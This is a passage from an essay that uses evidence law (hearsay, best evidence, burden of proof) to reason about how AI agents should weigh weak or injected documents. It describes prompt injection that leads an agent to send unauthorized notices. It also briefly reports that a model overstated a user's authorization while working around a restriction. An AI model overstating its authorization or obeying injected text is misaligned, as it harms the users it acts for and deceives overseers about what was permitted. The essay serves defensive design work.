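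That last rule is useful for AI agents. An email saying that the finance department has approved a payment shows only that someone wrote those words. The agent should look for the approval in a record that the finance department controls. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify, even though it was the company's most robust model on the outside test of prompt injection. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also overstated what a user had authorized while working around a restriction. Developers therefore have to test separately whether a model resists hostile documents and whether it checks claims of authority.

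An agent that follows text with no authority can also bind the company. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If injected text caused the manager's agent to send a termination notice, the company might have to honor it, at least if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake.

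A document's instructions sometimes have authority. If the manager tells her agent to follow the legal department's checklist, the agent should follow it for that task. A ranking that always puts tool results last could give the checklist no more weight than a stranger's email. MATRIX, the record-keeping software that Salas developed, stores policies and delegations of authority separately from facts. But a model still decides which policies apply, so it can give authority to the wrong document.

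Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that when one agent passes work to another, it should never pass on more authority than it has. If the manager's agent may draft notices but not send them, any agent it asks for help should also be unable to send them, whatever a document tells it to do. OAuth 2.0, the main standard for granting such permissions, handles a single handover well, but no standard in use can verify a whole chain. Many companies also lack the records to verify one themselves. Only 21.9 percent of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys. If several agents use the same key, the key's log may not show which agent acted or who authorized it.

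## Excluding weak evidence or giving it less weight

If a designer keeps a supplier's email away from the model that plans an agent's actions, hidden instructions in the email cannot reach that model, but neither can anything useful. Courts accept a similar loss when they exclude relevant evidence. They could instead admit everything and give weak evidence less weight. Whether AI systems should exclude evidence too depends on why courts do it, which scholars have never agreed on.

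### Why courts exclude relevant evidence

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, traced the rules of evidence to the jury in the 1890s. His explanation works only if some evidence is worth less than it seems, untrained jurors will overvalue it, and judges can recognize it and keep it from them. The hearsay exceptions fit this account. *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (Sevier, 2023) points out that most of them cover statements that courts consider reliable, so the hearsay that jurors hear is mostly hard to overvalue. But the Federal Rules also apply when a judge sits without a jury, which distrust of jurors cannot explain.

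Edmund Morgan, who later analyzed the hearsay dangers, thought the adversary system was a better explanation for the hearsay rule. Each party is responsible for testing the other's evidence, and nobody can cross-examine a declarant who isn't in court. On this view, the rule protects the opposing party, which would explain why that party can waive it by not objecting. The jury then hears the statement, however gullible the jurors may be.

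Nance (1988) argued in *Best Evidence Principle* that a party should present the best evidence reasonably available. Parties know what evidence exists, and may prefer a weaker item because it is cheaper or more favorable. A court that refuses the weaker item gives them a reason to bring the better one. *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* similarly judges a rule by whether it encourages parties to find and present useful evidence before any judge has to rule on an objection.

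Nance was responding to decisions such as *United States v. Gonzales-Benitez*, in which the defendants argued that tapes of conversations were better evidence of what was said than an informant's testimony. The court answered that the best evidence rule applies only to proving what a document or recording contains. Nance thought the court should have considered whether a broader principle applied, though not that the defendants should necessarily have won.

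*Should the Courts Incorporate a Best Evidence Rule* (Imwinkelried, 1999) quotes an English chief justice who in 1700 required "the best proof that the nature of the thing will afford." Thayer argued that courts had never enforced this as a general rule of exclusion, except for documents. Imwinkelried opposed reviving it for scientific testimony because evidence can be good enough to admit without being the best, and the rule would blur this line between admissibility and weight.

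In the 1820s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that evidence should be excluded only if it was irrelevant or superfluous, or if producing it would cause more delay, expense and trouble than it was worth. Excluding a piece of evidence gives it a weight of zero, which is usually too low. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and a source is right 60 percent of the time. Following that source gives a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, compared with 50 percent if it is excluded.

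### Whether jurors overvalue hearsay

Thayer's explanation depends on a claim about people that psychologists can test. In *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992) asked 162 students to judge a lawyer accused of inventing a defense for his client. The eyewitnesses were graduate students who had watched two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*. Other graduate students watched recordings of the eyewitnesses' accounts and testified secondhand a day or a week later.

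The mock jurors rated the eyewitnesses' testimony as more accurate, more useful and of higher quality than the hearsay witnesses'. They also noticed differences among the hearsay witnesses. Those who testified after a day correctly recalled 13 events on average, compared with fewer than 5 for those who waited a week, and the average quality rating fell from 4.62 to 3.07. The number of events the eyewitnesses recalled also varied widely, from 30 to 11, but the mock jurors rated the quality of their testimony about the same. If courts excluded evidence because jurors are bad at judging it, this experiment would give them more reason to exclude eyewitness testimony than hearsay.

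None of this affected the verdicts. Kovera and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, strong hearsay was no more likely to lead to a conviction than no hearsay. In the other, by Peter Miene and colleagues, mock jurors convicted less often after hearing a hearsay witness than after hearing an eyewitness who gave almost the same facts. Miene and colleagues concluded that their participants may have undervalued hearsay.

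Sevier repeated the main tests with new participants. In his first experiment, 156 people read about a theft from a convenience store and rated the evidence from 1 to 7. When an employee who had seen the thief testified, the average rating was 4.09. It fell to 3.23 when his manager repeated the account, to 2.88 when the store's owner repeated what the manager had said, and to 2.15 when the owner's business partner repeated what the owner had said.

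The reason for using hearsay also mattered in a second experiment with 118 people. The average rating was 5.51 when a customer testified about the theft and 4.69 when he had died and a 911 operator repeated his call. Participants gave the call even less weight if the prosecutor had kept the customer out of court to protect him from cross-examination.

People therefore discount hearsay and adjust the discount for good reasons, although these experiments cannot show that they discount it by the right amount. The discount may also depend on the kind of case. In a mock trial for sexual assault, jurors convicted about as often on hearsay as on the victim's own testimony.

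Sevier concludes that the accuracy rationale for the hearsay rule has failed, and he would replace it with a rationale closer to Morgan's. In an earlier study by Sevier, 79 percent of participants explained their unhappiness with hearsay in terms of fairness to the defendant. He would exclude only "accusatory" hearsay, meaning statements that intentionally implicate a party in wrongdoing, so that people could question their accusers.

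### How English civil courts weigh hearsay

Since 1997, section 1 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* has barred civil courts in England and Wales from excluding evidence because it is hearsay, "of whatever degree." The courts can give it less weight instead. The Act does not apply to criminal trials.

A party that plans to use hearsay must give the other side reasonable notice. If it doesn't, the court still admits the evidence but may give it less weight or penalize the party in costs. Court rules can also let the other side call and cross-examine the person who made the statement. Section 4 requires the court to consider anything that bears on the evidence's reliability, and lists six factors in particular. Most of these factors translate easily into questions about the contract example.

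| Factor in section 4 | Question about the manager's documents |
|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the original speaker? | Could the assistant have asked the employee what she meant? |
| Did the speaker make the statement at the time of the events? | Did she write her email after the last meeting or a year later? |
| Does the evidence involve multiple hearsay? | Does the AI summary repeat the email? |
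| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | Did she want to reassure a nervous colleague? |
| Was it an edited or joint account, or made for a particular purpose? | What did the other AI system leave out when it wrote its table? |
| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation? | Did someone send a screenshot of one clause instead of the file? |

The first and last factors keep much of the pressure that Nance wanted. Evidence counts for less if the party offering it could have called the witness but chose not to. Sevier's participants made the same adjustment without a statute to guide them.

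None of the factors is decisive. Judiciary UK's *Law Sheet No.4 Hearsay Evidence* (2014), a guide for coroners, says that a document may deserve considerable weight even if its author is unknown, while false motives can make other evidence dangerous to rely on. The Act also gives no formula for combining the factors. English civil cases rarely have juries, so a judge usually decides how much weight the evidence deserves.

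American reformers have proposed narrower changes. Bellin's *eHearsay* proposes admitting many text messages and social media posts that witnesses wrote soon after an event, partly because an electronic record preserves the exact words. Both the Act and Bellin's proposal assume that the fact-finder can hear a weak statement without relying on it too much.

### Whether models discount a source they are told is weak

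Models often prefer official sources when they have no instructions about which source to trust. A harder test is whether they give a source less weight after being told it is unreliable.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions, then added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and measured the change in log-odds, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an answer with probability *p*.

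They also told two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how often a source was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, probability theory gives the correct shift:

shift = log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

A source that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should produce no shift. A hint from a less accurate source should make the hinted answer less likely. Yet both models moved toward the hinted answer even when the prompt said that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the shift increased by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

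A hint from a source described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced an average shift of about 0.44 toward the source's answer, enough to raise an answer that started at 25 percent to about 34 percent. The dog's hint produced an average shift of at least 2, enough to raise the same answer to about 71 percent. Guo and colleagues also put hints inside a mock retrieved document with an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

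The models responded much better to direct statements. When told in a professor's hint that the answer was not X, both models moved away from X. Labeling a document unreliable may therefore accomplish less than stating which claim in it is wrong, though a designer usually doesn't know in advance which claim is wrong. The models had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading systems.

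In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 larger or better-known models, including GPT-5, in a setup that closely resembles hearsay. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site had given a certain figure, and then asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones only about as often as chance would predict. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

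Newer and larger models were better at moving their answers toward true figures, but not at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. The test was hard because every source was a news site, while Schuster and colleagues compared different categories of source, such as newspapers and social media users. A model that already knew the right figure also had no good reason to change its answer, whichever site it was shown. Asking models to rate a source's reliability before answering helped, which suggests they had some relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

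### When a better source is present

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models could ignore untrustworthy documents when instructed to in the prompt. They wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources that ranged from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labeled each with a web address. The table shows how often each model failed when one document was fan fiction.

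| Model | Fan fiction was the only source | Britannica gave a different answer | Model summarized both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

In the first column, the right response was to decline to answer. In the last column, a model failed if it included information found only in the fan fiction. These models are now old, but the pattern is useful. When o3 had no better source, it almost always repeated a number from a fictional story despite the warning. When Britannica contradicted the story, o3 nearly always chose Britannica. When it wrote a summary and the two documents contributed different facts, it used the fictional document about half the time.

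The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used with caution, but its summary then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

These results support Thayer's explanation for models more strongly than the mock trials support it for jurors. They also support Nance's. A warning had little effect when a weak source stood alone, but adding a good source that disagreed with it solved most of the problem. The manager's assistant would therefore gain more from opening the contract than from a label calling the employee's email unreliable.

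### Filtering and weighing compared

A developer can remove weak documents before the model writes anything, or leave them in the context window and rely on the model to give them less weight. To compare the two methods, the developer has to count the wrong answers each one allows and the correct answers each one loses.

Suppose 1,000 questions each have one weak source, and these sources are right 60 percent of the time. A model that nearly always repeats its source will give about 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones. Filtering out every weak source will prevent the 400 errors but also lose the 600 correct answers, unless the system finds the information elsewhere.

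Suppose another 1,000 questions each have a good source that contradicts a weak one. If the model makes as few mistakes as o3 did with Britannica and fan fiction, it will get about 28 wrong. A perfect filter could prevent those errors, but one that removed 5 percent of the good sources could lose up to 50 correct answers. Filtering therefore prevents the most errors when the weak source is the only one, but it also loses the most correct answers in that case.

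The loss can be enormous. Raja could not get the system that graded transmitters to serve more than 4.8 percent of claims.

Some systems try to estimate each document's credibility and use that estimate while writing the answer. *CrEst* (2025) assumes that credible documents tend to resemble the other documents the search found. It measures these similarities and adjusts each document's influence to match, either from outside the model or by changing the model's internal signals. It still outperformed other approaches when researchers added more unreliable documents.

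Similarity is a risky substitute for credibility, though. In the contract example, the company can leave on ninety days' notice according to the employee's email, the AI summary and clause 14. Only clause 22 differs, so a method like this could give the lowest weight to the passage that matters most. Sites that copy one another would also look credible. The factors in section 4 are safer because they concern where a statement came from instead of how many others agree with it.

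### Declining to answer

A court usually cannot refuse to decide a case because the evidence is inadequate. Instead, the party with the burden of proof loses. An AI system can decline to answer, but many models do so too rarely once they are given documents.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In the paper's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. The rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. Some of the drop was welcome, because the documents made more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

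Bentham's objection to excluding evidence applies to the simplest remedy, which is for models to decline whenever the documents are insufficient. Leading models still answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, and a strict rule would lose those correct answers.

However, the loss is smaller than it looks, because some of those answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and many came from what the models had learned in training. Models can't answer questions about the manager's private contract from training, so she would lose many fewer correct answers under a strict rule than someone asking about a famous actor would.

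Joren and colleagues preferred a method that combined the sufficiency of the documents with the model's confidence and let developers choose when the system should decline. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 percent. Training open models on examples that said "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

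The burden of proof offers a way to choose the threshold. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent, the same as the ordinary civil standard. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90 percent, closer to what a criminal court requires. The lower threshold would be enough for a rough answer, but not for a termination notice.

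Lawyers also separate the burden of persuading the fact-finder from the burden of production, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to decide in the party's favor. Sufficient context resembles the burden of production because it does not require the documents to be true. The employee's email would pass because it contains a plausible answer to the manager's question, and so would a fan fiction story. A system that checks only for sufficient context would still confidently give the wrong answer.

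An older view of the hearsay rule suggests how to fill this gap. According to Sevier, lawyers at first defended the rule as a way to prevent guilty verdicts based on insufficient evidence. An assistant could likewise use the email to find the contract or to support a better source, but refuse to answer from the email alone. If it could not open the contract, it would tell the manager what the employee believed and say that it had found no document establishing a right to leave.

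### Objections to the comparison

**An AI assistant has no opponent to raise objections.** English judges can weigh hearsay sensibly, partly because the other side receives notice and may question the person who made the statement. A designer who copied the six factors without these safeguards would have nobody to answer the questions they raise. The assistant can do some of this work itself. It can give notice by telling the manager that a claim is secondhand, and it can message the employee to ask whether she read clause 22. Roth's doubts about cross-examination suggest that such substitutes are worth having even in court.

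Morgan's concern with fairness to an opponent mostly does not apply here, because the manager's question has no opposing party, but it does apply when an answer accuses someone. If a user asks whether a local builder has committed fraud, the builder cannot object to an anonymous post before the assistant repeats it. Sevier's distinction between accusatory and other hearsay would work well in such cases. The assistant could report an unverified complaint about parking but leave out an unverified accusation of a crime.

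A jury that gives a letter too much weight affects one case, while a model that makes the same mistake can repeat it across millions of answers. At a million answers a day, an error rate of 0.5 percent means 5,000 wrong answers daily. But scale also lets developers measure how reliable a type of source is, which courts can only guess. For example, developers could check 1,000 internal emails against the contracts those emails describe and use the results to decide how much weight such emails should get. This would work less well for web pages, because people who learned how the system weighs sources could write pages to exploit it. Excluding a source entirely is safer when strangers control it and a mistake would be serious.

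If a model can check sources easily, excluding weak evidence loses less than Bentham feared, because the assistant can open the contract instead of relying on the email. This strengthens Nance's argument. But when the email is the only record of a telephone call, excluding it would not produce anything better, so the assistant should report its contents and note its weaknesses.

**The same model may be both judge and witness.** Rule 605 bars a judge from testifying in a trial she presides over. A language model that weighs documents also brings information from its training, and a user may not be able to tell whether an answer came from the documents or the training. The model also can't reliably disregard a document it has already judged to be bad, as Gemini's grant program shows. Judges sitting without juries face a milder version of this problem when they read evidence and then exclude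 it.

A designer can separate the roles by having one model or program screen the documents and another write from those that pass, so the excluded text never enters the writing model's context window. This works better than telling a model to ignore the text, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. The writing model could also still answer from its training instead of the documents.
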